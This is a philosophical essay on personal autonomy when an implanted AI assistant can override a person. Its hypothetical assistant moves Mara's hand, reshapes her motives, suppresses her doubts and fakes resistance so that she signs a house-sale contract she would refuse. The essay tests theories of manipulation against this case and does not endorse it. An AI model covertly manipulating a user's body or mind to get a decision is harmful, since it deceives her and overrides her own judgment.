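# Autonomy and self-monitoring in a person whose actions an AI system can override

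## What it means for an AI system to override a person

An AI system overrides a person when it determines what she does in place of her own decision. It can act on her muscles, by moving a limb or holding it still, or it can change the desires and doubts that lead to her decision. Engineers already build devices that move people's hands under the direction of an AI model, and neurologists treat patients with implants that read brain activity and respond with electrical stimulation. Philosophers have debated what it takes to govern oneself for much longer, mostly using brainwashing and addiction as examples.

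An AI system that takes part in producing a person's actions, or the mental states behind them, is a co-agent. People usually discover problems in their own conduct by monitoring themselves, as when they notice a mistake, feel a doubt or object. Depending on where it intervenes, a co-agent could alter this self-monitoring along with the action.

### Mara and her assistant

Mara, a hypothetical person, has an AI assistant implanted in her brain and wired to the nerves of her arms. She has inherited her mother's house, and a buyer has given her a contract to sign. Left alone, she would notice a clause that lets the buyer delay payment for a year, doubt whether to sign, decide against it and put down the pen. The assistant tries to get her signature. Its designers may sincerely think the sale is good for her, and the analysis below does not assume they have bad intentions. The assistant can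 get the signature in five ways.

Under *movement override*, the assistant controls Mara's hand but leaves her thinking alone. She notices the clause, has doubts, decides not to sign, and then watches her fingers write her name. She has lost control only of the last step, the movement itself. She knows what she decided and that something overrode her decision, and once the current stops she can tell the buyer that the signature is not hers. The same mechanism could also freeze her hand when she wants to move it.

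In *standby override*, the assistant watches for signs that Mara is about to refuse and intervenes only if it detects them. Suppose she reads the clause, finds that she can live with it and signs. The assistant does nothing. She notices, doubts, decides and moves as she would have without the implant, except that with it she could not have avoided signing.

With *motive shaping*, the assistant changes how much things matter to Mara. She notices the clause and has doubts, but money matters more to her than it did last week and her mother's house matters less, so she signs anyway. The interference takes effect between her doubt and her decision. She still reasons from what she cares about and moves her own hand. If a friend asks why she signed, she can give an honest answer, but it will leave out how she came to care about those things.

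*Doubt suppression* weakens Mara's doubt without changing her values. When she reads the clause, she feels little or none of the unease it would have caused. If the assistant acts early enough, she reads past the clause without noticing it. She can still decide and move normally, but her decisions are based on poorer information. She is unlikely to complain, since a complaint would have to start from the doubt.

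Finally, in *produced resistance*, the assistant makes her feel reluctant to sign. She seems to be doubting, but the feeling has no effect on what happens, and she signs anyway. How many of her other resources remain depends on what causes her to sign. One is certainly impaired, though, because she may take the reluctance as proof that her own judgment was at work, and conclude that she weighed the objection and overcame it.

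### Four terms that come apart

Agency is the capacity to act intentionally. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the patient has not acted. Likewise, Mara has not acted when her hand moves under movement override.

Autonomy requires more than agency. To be autonomous, a person must govern her actions by motives and judgments that count as her own. Suppose a smoker who has resolved to quit walks to the shop, buys cigarettes and lights one. She has agency, because she does each of these things on purpose. But she has tried to disown the craving that moves her, so it is at least doubtful that she is governing herself.

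The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action, and it can be mistaken. For example, a pedestrian presses the button at a crossing where the lights run on a fixed timer. When the lights change, she feels that she has stopped the traffic.

Self-monitoring means noticing one's own errors, doubts and objections and letting them change what one does. A cook who salts the soup twice because she is talking to a guest has lapsed in self-monitoring, but she is still autonomous because she is making the dish she wants to make and feels in control of her actions. Under produced resistance, Mara meets only the first half of the definition, because she notices an objection but it doesn't change what she does.

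Autonomy is the hardest of these to define, and Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund explain why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). To act, a person must form an intention, which requires her to treat her own judgment about what to do as authoritative. Even when she obeys somebody else, she acts on her own judgment that she should obey. Every agent therefore has authority over herself simply by being an agent. But a political leader can hold office while others make the decisions, and a person can likewise make up her mind without being in control. The difficulty is explaining how she can lack control over her action if she defers to her own judgment whenever she acts.

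When generals dictate to a president, there is no mystery about how she is overruled, because she and the generals are different people. Buss and Westlund point out that a single mind has no second decision-maker. Mara's implant adds one, at least under movement override, where an engineer could distinguish her refusal from the current that overrode it. Motive shaping brings the puzzle back, because the assistant then influences her movements through her own wants and judgment. Like any agent, she must treat that judgment as authoritative, but in doing so she defers to the assistant's work, and she has no other judgment to consult.

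Outside influence need not undermine self-government, since everything anyone does is a response to circumstances she did not choose. The task is to distinguish influences that undermine autonomy from those that merely contribute to it. In a case like Mara's, the distinction might depend on whether she now endorses her motives, whether the influence bypassed her reasoning, whether the system had the power to override her at all, or whether the system has become part of her.

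### Devices that move the body

Electrical muscle stimulation sends current through the skin and makes muscles contract without the person's command. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) considers it alongside exoskeletons, inflatable actuators and currents that disturb the sense of balance. The paper came out of a five-day workshop of 24 specialists and appeared at CHI 2026, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. It is an expert agenda and doesn't systematically count devices, but it covers the range of control well. This range runs from systems that prompt a movement for the user to carry out to systems that generate the movement themselves, which the user finds difficult or impossible to resist in the moment.

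Mueller and colleagues describe control along four dimensions: agency, directness (explicit or implicit control), who initiates a change of control, and whether control is visible. They use "agency" for both the control a user has and the control she perceives, which we need to keep apart in Mara's case. They do recognise that the two can differ, noting that a computer may control someone's body without that person being aware of it.

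Some systems prevent actions. Industrial devices can keep an inattentive worker away from a hazard, and lane-keeping systems turn a car's steering wheel. Problems arise when the system's model of the user is wrong. For example, a car may brake for a small animal when the driver would have kept going for fear of being hit from behind. An exoskeleton may treat the gentle lifting of a child as part of a workout and add force.

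Human Operator (2026) uses a general AI model to control the stimulation. Six people built it at MIT's *Hard Mode*, a 48-hour hardware hackathon held from 6 to 8 March 2026. The wearer says "Hey Operator" and makes a request, while a head-mounted camera captures the scene. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, turns the request and the image into a series of motor commands; the team used Anthropic's Claude, according to MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator*. A small controller board then switches relays that direct pulses to electrodes on the arm. The pulses briefly move a finger or the wrist, as the team describes in Human Operator's *We gave AI a body*.

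Human Operator's demonstrated range is small. The demonstrations Min described to Euronews in *What if AI could move your hand?* were a wave, some piano notes and an "OK" sign, and the published code drives three fingers. Demonstrations show that the chain from camera to muscle can work, but not how often it does. The team's Human Operator code repository includes another demonstration in which detecting a ball triggers an avoidance response, so an event in the world sets off the stimulation. On a project page also titled *Human Operator*, one of the builders calls the work a provocation about agency and control, which seems the right way to take it.

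*Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at CHI 2026, describes a more developed system built at the University of Chicago. Suppose a traveller in Germany cannot work out how to open a tilt-turn window and asks for help. Smart glasses supply a picture, a motion-tracking suit supplies her posture, and the software adds her location. A language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) writes a description of how to open the window, converts it into movements that start from her current pose, then selects matching stimulations from a list that the electrodes can deliver. Fixed rules check the result against the limits of human joints. For this window, the model generated a 180-degree turn of the wrist, which is anatomically impossible, and the rules spread the turn over the elbow and shoulder.

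Before anything moves, the system reads out a summary of what it will stimulate and waits for the user to confirm. She can stop it by voice or by moving the joint the opposite way, which the tracker detects. Ho and colleagues argue that these features preserve the user's autonomy. That is fair as long as the features work, because she authorises the movement beforehand and can withdraw her permission while it is under way. But the safeguards are a design choice, and the same current without them would be movement override.

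Any such override would be weak at present. Current applied through the skin reaches deep muscles poorly, precise movements remain difficult, and the force is often too weak to open a stiff mechanism. The system took 23.6 seconds on average to generate a set of instructions. Pedro Lopes, who supervised the project, told the University of Chicago that the equipment is not yet suited to everyday wear.

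The Chicago study also offers some evidence on self-monitoring. Twelve participants each attempted six tasks, and in five of these the researchers planted errors in the first set of instructions: stimulation of the wrong hand, rotation of the neck instead of the hand, or steps in the wrong order. The researchers had generated all the instructions in advance, and an experimenter triggered them when a participant gave a spoken command. They also removed the spoken preview, so participants had only the movements to go by. Participants succeeded in 92 per cent of the 72 trials. On the tasks with planted errors, they succeeded without asking for new instructions in 28 per cent of trials, and in about two-thirds they recovered by telling the system to think again.

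So people can catch a machine's mistakes in their own limbs, but not always. Four participants found a purpose in movements that the researchers had meant as errors. One took some meaningless elbow movements in the camera task as an invitation to look through the viewfinder. The conditions also favoured detection, because participants knew the goal beforehand, could see whether the bottle had opened, and had nothing interfering with their judgment while they looked. Mara has those advantages under movement override but loses some of them under motive shaping and doubt suppression.

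Muscle stimulation can start from the user's own action rather than the machine's plan. In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) propose a technique in which the user's muscle signals trigger the current, which speeds up an action she is already starting.

### Implants that sense and respond

Deep brain stimulation delivers electrical pulses through electrodes that surgeons implant in particular brain structures. In the conventional form, a clinician sets the strength and timing of the pulses, and the device delivers them regardless of what the brain is doing. A closed-loop device adjusts its own stimulation in response to brain activity. Lu and Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, divide the loop into sensing, decoding and stimulation. Electrodes record electrical activity, such as the combined signal of many neurons near the tip. Software extracts a biomarker, a measurable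 feature that represents some state of the brain, and compares that state with a target. The device then changes its output. The simplest controllers use a threshold, stimulating when the strength of a certain rhythm exceeds a set level. More elaborate ones adjust the current continuously.

Epilepsy is the best-established use. A responsive neurostimulator monitors the brain for the electrical pattern of a coming seizure and sends brief pulses to the place where seizures start, or to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved such a device, and Lu and Miao report that seizures fell by a median of 82 per cent after three years among 324 patients. In Parkinson's disease, adaptive deep brain stimulation tracks the beta rhythm (13 to 30 cycles per second) in a brain structure involved in movement. It has the CE mark, which permits sale in Europe.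 Regulators have also approved closed-loop spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain.

Brain stimulation of this kind is at a much earlier stage for depression. Lu and Miao cite a single patient in whom activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, triggered stimulation elsewhere in the brain. The patient went into rapid and lasting remission. One case cannot show how often that would happen or how much of the recovery was due to the stimulation.

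These loops respond within roughly a tenth to half of a second, too quickly for the spoken confirmation that the Chicago system requires, so a patient who agrees to the treatment cannot approve each pulse.

### Which of the five versions exist

Devices can override a person's movement in the sense that they can move her muscles without her command. The two AI-driven systems do this for a few movements, normally at the wearer's request, and neither is designed to go against her decisions.

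Standby override already exists in part. Responsive neurostimulators monitor continuously and act only when triggered, and lane-keeping systems do much the same in a car. FIXical I/O, a related project that the EmD Lab at the University of Maryland presented at CHI 2026, combines real-time error sensing with physical intervention while people learn sequences of finger movements. These systems respond to a seizure, a drifting car or a finger error. Mara's assistant would have to detect that she was about to refuse a contract, and these systems can do nothing close to that.

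Motive shaping exists in part, if one reads the depression case generously. There, a device relieved a person's depression by responding to her brain activity, and such relief plausibly changes what a person wants and how much things matter to her. But improving someone's overall mood is very different from making her care more about money and less about her mother's house.

The forms of doubt suppression and produced resistance that Mara encounters are hypothetical. The approved devices respond to seizures, to a rhythm linked with movement symptoms and to signals in the spinal cord, not to doubts about a contract. Whether cruder methods can weaken doubts or cause a feeling of objecting is a separate question for experiment. Her assistant as a whole is also hypothetical, because it combines abilities that the devices described here keep separate. The language models in the muscle-stimulation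 systems can interpret an open-ended request but act only through the skin, while the implants act inside the skull but use a narrow signal for a medical purpose.

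## The view that present endorsement is enough

According to one group of philosophers, whether Mara governs herself depends only on how she is when she acts. They hold that she is autonomous if her motives fit her own point of view, however she came to have it. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Buss and Westlund call such accounts "coherentist" because they require a person's motives to cohere with some mental state that represents her point of view. The accounts differ over which mental state that is.

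The case for the view starts from the fact that nobody chooses the values she starts with. Suppose a woman loves the cello because her musician parents brought her up to love it. She practises every day and is glad to. It would be odd to tell her that she isn't governing herself just because her parents caused the love. If governing herself required her to have chosen that love, it would also require her to have chosen the values behind that choice, and so on without end.

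The view also explains what goes wrong in compulsion. A man who washes his hands forty times a day and wishes he could stop is acting against his own standpoint. We can see that he lacks control without knowing how the compulsion began.

Finally, the view gives a plausible account of welcome interventions. A patient might start to care about her friends again after brain stimulation relieves her depression. If she is glad to care about them, the motive seems to be hers, even though an electrode helped to cause it. If artificial causes always counted against autonomy, we would have to say that the treatment reduced her autonomy, when it appears to have restored it.

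### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version of the view in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Gary Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers also use his account to explain autonomy.

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as drink coffee. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. He needs the extra term because someone can want a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor might want to crave a drug in order to know what the craving feels like, without wanting it to make him take the drug.

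Frankfurt then compares three drug addicts who have the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He wants both to take the drug and not to take it, but he wants the second desire to win. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by the craving. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it faded.

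The willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would win whether he wanted it to or not. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and of his own free will, since one reason the craving moves him is that he wants it to. On this account, Mara can act on motives that are her own even if she could not have had different ones.

In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He thinks both of them may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who each flick a different switch for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible. If he is right, we can't infer that Mara lacks autonomy just because her assistant's designers are to blame for what she does.

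### Values and plans

Watson's own essay in the anthology, "Free Agency", locates a person's standpoint in her values, which are the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, describe as making up a good and defensible life. A person can want something without valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing at all in favour of doing so. A person acts freely when her values determine what she does, and unfreely when something else moves her to act against them.

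Michael Bratman's account also considers a person's plans. Buss and Westlund explain its appeal by noting that people persist through time, so a person's point of view may be more than what she wants at one moment. Consider a woman who has saved for two years to train as a nurse and suddenly wants to spend the money on a car. Her plan seems a better guide to her point of view than her mood that afternoon. But Buss and Westlund also point out that a person can govern herself in abandoning a plan, so acting against her plans does not by itself show that she has lost control.

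To make Mara pass Frankfurt's test, an assistant would have to change which desire she wants to act on. To make her pass Watson's, it would have to change her judgment about whether keeping her mother's house is worthwhile, and for Bratman's, perhaps also her plan to live there.

Watson's account gives Mara some protection against brief interference. He notes that someone may judge the object of a desire worth pursuing only while she has the desire, and later regret having been influenced by it. If the assistant made money seem more important to Mara only while the contract was on offer, her judgment in a cool moment would still count against the sale. But she would approve of the sale even in a cool moment if the assistant had permanently changed her values. She therefore does better on the test when the interference is more thorough and lasting.

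### Being worked like a marionette and being given a character

Critics of Frankfurt have long objected that someone else could produce a person's second-order volitions. A neurologist, or a devil with a neurologist's skills, might control a woman's mind moment by moment, choosing each thought and desire as she has it. Or he might give her a stable character one night and then leave her alone, so that she responds to later events out of that character.

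A defender of present endorsement can treat these cases differently. When the neurologist controls the woman from moment to moment, she may seem to endorse what she does, but nothing about her lasts from one moment to the next unless he decides it should, so it is hard to find a standpoint that is hers. If he instead gives her a character and leaves, she has a standpoint and acts on it, and only her history is unusual.

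Eleonore Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, makes a similar distinction using two characters from Dostoevsky's *The Possessed*. She argues that if Verkhovensky continuously produced thoughts in Stavrogin, Stavrogin would no longer be a person but something like a puppet. If Verkhovensky did so only occasionally, Stavrogin's own intellect would accept or reject each thought, and his resulting volitions would be his own.

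Frankfurt responded to his critics in "Three Concepts of Free Action II" (1975) and returned to the subject about thirty years later in a reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, which Cyr quotes in *Carving a Life from Legacy* (2018). In that reply, he says that a manipulator may give someone "a new character", and that that person is then morally responsible for the choices that follow from it. Circumstances we don't control shape all of us and sometimes change us radically. He thinks it makes no difference whether those circumstances are natural forces or another person's designs.

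This position is hard to accept, but it is consistent. It remains unclear where the line falls between controlling someone continuously and giving them a character. Mara's assistant might leave her alone for months and then interfere with one decision about one contract, which is far from continuous control but doesn't give her a character either.

### A man who sets his own preferences

Taylor Cyr defends Frankfurt using Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". At twelve, Mark has a brain tumour that raises the level of a natural opiate in his brain, so he is almost completely happy. Treatment removes the tumour but damages his brain, and for nearly two decades he feels little but dread and sadness. Dr Durrani then fills the damaged region with a foam that acts as an artificial neural network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men.

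At first Mark likes everything, and rates even bad music at least 18 out of 20. Durrani's software then gives him an imaginary slider that sets how much pleasure he takes in things, and he has to decide what to enjoy. He makes himself crave fruit instead of junk food, for his health. He spends a week interested in nobody, then reverses the settings when a woman called Julia walks into the bookshop where he works. He falls in love with her but worries that his choice was artificial. At the end of the story, he looks at his father and reflects that his parents and millions of ancestors were already in his head, and he doubts that 4,000 more people make much difference.

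Cyr turns this thought into an argument. Nobody has existed forever, so anyone who acts freely must have a first free action. She cannot have had control over the character from which she performed it, because such control would have required an earlier free action. So either nobody ever acts freely, or people can act freely from a character over which they had no control. If the second is true, lack of control over her character doesn't disqualify a manipulated person either, as long as she has the right psychological structure when she acts.

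Cyr applies this to an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a kind woman named Beth wakes up with a killer's values after psychologists have replaced her own. He thinks Beth can act freely but is less free than a typical adult. He holds that freedom comes in degrees, just as a novice at tennis has some control over where her serve lands and an expert has more.

The argument succeeds against the view that a person must control her whole character to be autonomous. It does less to show that every way of acquiring a character is equally good. A child's first values don't replace any others, whereas Beth's new values replaced ones she had worked for years to develop. Cyr also concedes that Beth has less control over her behaviour because she has had less control over what she is like, which is a fact about her past. Her present endorsement may be enough to make her free to some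 extent, but it doesn't settle how free she is.

Mark is also better placed than Mara. He agreed to the implant, he knows what it does and he operates the slider himself. Cyr considers whether knowing the origin of one's psychology makes the difference, and rejects the idea because ordinary people can't trace where their motives came from either. Cyr seems right that autonomy doesn't require such knowledge, but one might still hope that it would help Mara.

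Suppose the assistant makes her intensely loyal to the buyer and then tells her what it did. She can now ask herself whether she wants to keep this implanted loyalty, but if it is strong enough, she will consider the question as a loyal person. She may answer that she knows where the feeling came from and is grateful for it. According to the view, she is then autonomous, and it would be hard to complain that she was ignorant. Knowing about the implant helps her only if the assistant has left unchanged some part of her outlook from which she could object.

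### Testing the view on Mara

Movement override is the easy case. Frankfurt distinguishes the freedom to do what one wants from the freedom of one's will, and overriding a movement need only restrict the first. Mara still wants to act on her refusal, but she can't because the system overrides her finger movements.

In standby override, the assistant does nothing if Mara chooses to sign, so she acts on motives she endorses and is therefore autonomous on this view. This fits Frankfurt's 1969 argument that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided.

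Whether motive shaping undermines her autonomy depends on which desires the assistant changes. If it strengthens only her desire for money, while she still wants to be moved by her attachment to the house, she is like the unwilling addict. If it also changes which desire she wants to be moved by, she signs willingly. Frankfurt could accept that result, since he accepts it when a manipulator gives someone a new character.

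Doubt suppression causes more trouble for this view. Mara still has the values that would have led her to refuse, but they would have influenced her decision about this contract through her doubt. Once the assistant has weakened that doubt, she considers her desire to sign, finds nothing against it and sincerely endorses it. The doubt would have made her withhold that endorsement.

A defender might reply that Mara merely lacks information. If the buyer had hidden the clause, he would have deceived her, but she would still have governed herself in deciding to sign. Buss and Westlund note that coherentists don't require a person's attitudes to be well informed, and that Othello is the author of his own actions when he kills Desdemona, although he is wrong about her. The reply works reasonably well if the assistant makes Mara read past the clause. It works much less well if she reads the clause,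 understands it and feels no unease, because then she has the information but lacks her own reaction to it.

The defender could instead distinguish between controlling a person continually and giving her a character. An assistant that monitors Mara and weakens each doubt as it comes up is controlling her continually, so she is closer to a marionette. This reply is better, but it changes the view. Mara's autonomy would then depend on what keeps her endorsement in place, which we cannot find out by checking whether her motives fit her standpoint. The reply also does not cover a single act of suppression, which would be enough for the assistant to get the one signature it needs.

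Bennett Helm argues in *Freedom of the Heart* that accounts of freedom typically omit the freedom to change what one cares about, and he gives emotions a central role in determining what a person values. If he is right, Mara's unease could have stopped the sale and might also have led her to discover that she cared about the house more than she had thought. She may have lost that chance too, and an account based only on whether her motives fit her present standpoint leaves out this loss.

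### Who endorses the endorser?

Frankfurt's hierarchy also has a problem that doesn't depend on manipulation. If a first-order desire counts as a person's own because she wants to be moved by it, we can ask why that second want counts as her own. Watson pointed out that second-order volitions are just desires, so adding them to a conflict creates more competing desires without giving any of them special authority. A person could be indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins, just as the wanton is indifferent to which of his first-order desires wins. Adding a third-order desire would leave the same question unanswered.

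Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He wrote that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, and no question remains about whether she wants to want it. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it just means refusing to go any higher. If it means something more, he argued, then the commitment is what makes the desire her own, and the hierarchy of desires is secondary.

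Stump stops the regress in another way. On her revision of Frankfurt's account, a person forms a second-order desire by reasoning about her first-order desires, even if she reasons badly. Asking whether she wants that second-order desire just means going over the same reasoning again. Stump's example is a man whose Baptist upbringing left him with a desire to avoid alcohol and a desire to have that desire. He gives up the religion and joins a sailing club where people drink beer after races. For a while he may need a third-order desire to get rid of his old second-order one, but that third-order desire only reflects his new opinion of drinking, so there is no need for an endless series of higher-order desires.

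This is a good answer to the regress, but it makes autonomy depend on whether the reasoning is the person's own. Stump says that if Verkhovensky directly produced some reasoning in Stavrogin's mind, the reasoning would be Verkhovensky's. To apply that to Mara, we have to know what caused her thoughts, which the original view was supposed to make unnecessary.

Watson's own account ends the regress because a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values, so she can't reject them all at once. But that doesn't help if someone else has supplied the values. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson suggested that the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and he admitted in a footnote that the same difficulty applies to his own essay.

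Frankfurt later turned to wholeheartedness. Buss and Westlund report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* that he came to rely on a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance" to being moved by them. A woman can be satisfied with her job in this sense because she has no urge to change anything, even if she never decided to be satisfied. This ends the regress, because satisfaction is not another desire that needs endorsement. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, agrees that the idea solves the regress but argues that it is too weak to serve as a criterion of personhood.

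The weakness is clear in Mara's case. If wholeheartedness is the absence of restlessness and resistance, her assistant can produce it directly by suppressing her doubts. Adding resistance has the opposite effect. Suppose Mara has good reasons of her own to sign, and the assistant adds a feeling of reluctance that doesn't change why she signs. She is then no longer fully satisfied with her motive, although her values and reasons are the same as before. The assistant can therefore create or destroy her wholeheartedness without changing anything else in her standpoint.

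Frankfurt introduced wholeheartedness to show that a person has no further question to ask about where she stands. It can show this only if any objection she had would have had some chance of being felt. If the assistant would have removed any objection, Mara feels wholehearted whatever her values are, so the feeling is no evidence that they support the sale. Frankfurt's defenders can say that ordinary wholeheartedness also has causes, such as a placid temperament or a good night's sleep, but the problem in Mara's case is that she could not have felt an objection.

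So Frankfurt's answer stops the regress, but I don't think it survives when the system produces the wholeheartedness.

Autonomy may still require present endorsement, since the unwilling addict lacks it and that is a real misfortune for him. On Gerald Dworkin's early account, which Buss and Westlund also describe, a person is autonomous only if she identifies with her motives and other people have not influenced that identification so decisively that it is not her own choice.

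## The view that the person's own reasoning must not be bypassed

Dworkin's requirement about the influence of other people makes Mara's past relevant to whether she governs herself. Several philosophers with similar accounts of autonomy hold that a person must be able to assess her motives and adjust them accordingly, and that she must not have acquired her attitudes in a way that avoided this capacity. Changing someone's attitudes in such a way is called bypassing.

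An estate agent who warns Mara that she will never afford the roof repairs is trying to influence her through her own judgment. She can get a quote from a roofer or decide that the agent is exaggerating. If an assistant instead makes money feel more important to her, it gives her no claim to check.

Most arguments about bypassing come from the philosophy of moral responsibility, which is about when people deserve praise or blame. Responsibility and autonomy are closely related. In their notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buss and Westlund treat the minimal conditions for governing an action as conditions for being accountable for it. But according to *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024), Fischer thinks that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. If he is right, Mara could be to blame for signing even if she didn't govern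 herself when she signed.

### Responding to reasons

Philosophers disagree about what the capacity to assess one's motives involves. Reasons-responsive accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, require that a person be able to recognise the reasons there actually are and be moved by them. Responsiveness-to-reasoning accounts require only that she can work out what follows from her own beliefs and desires and adjust her motives to fit. A man who throws away a salad because he thinks tomatoes are poisonous is responding to his own reasoning, although he has no good reason to waste the salad.

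John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's reasons-responsive account of moral responsibility has two conditions, one of which is that the process that produces the action, which they call a mechanism, must respond to reasons. The reasons the person recognises, or would recognise if things were different, must form a pattern that an outside observer can make sense of. Some of these must be moral reasons, and the pattern must have at least a minimal basis in reality. Suppose a woman who drives to work would take the train because fuel was too expensive at two pounds a litre, but would keep driving if it cost three. An observer could not make sense of this pattern, and we would doubt that she was treating the price as a reason.

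The other condition is that the mechanism must be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza think someone makes it his own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing himself as an agent and accepting that others may fairly resent him or be grateful to him for what he does.

Motive shaping probably leaves Mara's responsiveness to reasons intact. She would still refuse to sign if the buyer halved his offer, for example. It is less clear whether the mechanism is hers. She has long accepted blame and thanks for what she does after ordinary deliberation, but never for what she does after deliberation in which an implant changes the weight of her reasons. If the implant makes this a different mechanism, it isn't her own, but if it is the same mechanism working on altered desires, she took responsibility for it years ago. The two conditions don't determine which description is correct.

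Suppressing her doubts threatens her responsiveness to reasons. If the clause had let the buyer delay payment for ten years instead of one, the assistant would have weakened that doubt too. While the assistant is working, she is therefore barely receptive to reasons against signing, even if she reasons well about everything else. She counts as responsive only if we leave the assistant out of the mechanism, which is hard to justify when it is helping to produce her decision.

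### Replacing someone's values overnight

Alfred Mele's work is the best-known source of the idea of bypassing. Cyr's defence of Frankfurt drew on Mele's example of a kind woman who wakes up with a killer's values. De Marco and Cyr quote a later version, in which Mele pairs the woman with the man whose values she receives.

Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals but had some reservations, which he freely and deliberately got rid of. Sweet Sally is one of the gentlest people alive until a team of psychologists erases her values while she sleeps and implants Chuck's. They leave her memory alone, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, sees no good reason to resist it as long as she can get away with it, and kills him that afternoon.

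Chuck and Sally have similar values when they kill, and they may be equally good at recognising reasons and acting on them. Yet many people judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally isn't. Bypassing theorists attribute this difference to Chuck's and Sally's histories. De Marco and Cyr write in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* that bypassing occurs when an attitude is "acquired or modified" by a route that avoids a person's powers to control her own mind.

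The word "modified" matters for Mara because she already cared about money, so her assistant doesn't need to give her any new values. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr 2019) describes a closer parallel. A professor fails to persuade a talented student to give up her hobbies and friends for her studies, so he gets neuroscientists to make her care more about school and less about everything else. She is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned, but she weighs the reasons and stays home to study. This is motive shaping, and it shows how ordinary the result can look to the person herself.

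Some philosophers hold that a victim like Sally lacks responsibility because of how her action is related to her manipulators, the psychologists who used her. To test this, De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changed her values in much the same way. If Natalie isn't responsible either, the explanation can't be that someone manipulated her. Xiaofei Liu argues that such cases favour the manipulator-focused view, but De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, concludes that they give bypassing theorists no reason to adopt it.

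If the bypassing theorists are right, Mara's autonomy doesn't depend on what her assistant's designers intended. A hardware fault that made her care more about money would bypass her judgment just as much as a deliberate change would.

The theory also applies to changes for the better. Mele reverses his example so that the manipulators make Chuck more like Sally, and Chuck then does charitable deeds that would once have been unthinkable to him. Many people would give him no credit for them. By the same reasoning, Mara wouldn't be governing herself if the assistant made her generous and she gave the house to her brother. A patient who agrees to brain stimulation for depression differs from Mara because she has used her judgment to choose the treatment, even though the current then acts directly on her mood.

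Ordinary life provides harder cases. Some new parents and religious converts report profound changes in what they care about that they neither foresaw nor controlled. If a new father loves his daughter more than his career within an hour of her birth, that love probably didn't come from assessing anything. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that he isn't governing himself when he turns down a promotion to be with her. A bypassing theorist can reply that he still has his other values and can use them to assess this new love, whereas the psychologists erased the values that Sally would have needed. That seems right, but it means that self-government depends on how many of the person's other values remain to assess an attitude, as well as on how the attitude arose.

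### Reflecting on where a desire came from

John Christman turns this assessment into a test. As Buss and Westlund report it, he holds that someone acts autonomously on a desire only if she would not reject it after reflecting, in a "minimally rational" way, on how she came to have it. For example, a man who became a lawyer because his father admired lawyers may think about this and be untroubled. But if he found out that his father had bribed the art teacher to give him low marks, he might want to give up the law.

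The test gives sensible results for many artificial influences. The patient whose depression lifted would probably not reject her renewed interest in her friends if she remembered that an electrode had helped restore it. The student who stayed at home to study might well reject her new enthusiasm if she learned what her professor had done.

Sally's case is more difficult. If someone told her about the psychologists, she might be delighted with their work, because she would judge it by Chuck's values. So the test can rule out manipulation only if the influence the person is reflecting on does not distort the reflection.

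It is hard to say what undistorted reflection would be for Sally. If it means reflection from her old values, she would certainly reject the new ones. But many converts would also have been appalled by their later beliefs before converting, and we don't usually conclude that they have lost their autonomy. If it only means thinking clearly, Sally can already do that, and she passes the test. Mara is easier to judge if the assistant has changed only how much money matters to her. The rest of her outlook has survived, presumably including an objection to people secretly adjusting her brain, so she would reject the change if she reflected on it properly.

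Doubt suppression doesn't raise this difficulty, because it doesn't change Mara's values. Undistorted reflection is the reflection she would carry out with the assistant switched off. If she would then object to how she came to want the sale, Christman's condition is not met, and she is not autonomous in signing.

But she can't find this out by reflecting while the assistant is on. Suppose she asks herself, the night before she signs, whether she minds how she came to want to sell. An assistant that can weaken a doubt about a contract may also be able to weaken a doubt about her own motives. She finds no objection, but she would also find none if she had no implant and was happy to sell. If the assistant suppresses only a minor worry that she would have dismissed anyway, she may still be autonomous on Christman's test, but she has no way of knowing that either.

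Distortion could also lead her to disown a motive that had developed in an ordinary way, if the assistant made her wish to sell feel alien. Requiring undistorted reflection protects her here too, since her rejection of the motive wouldn't count.

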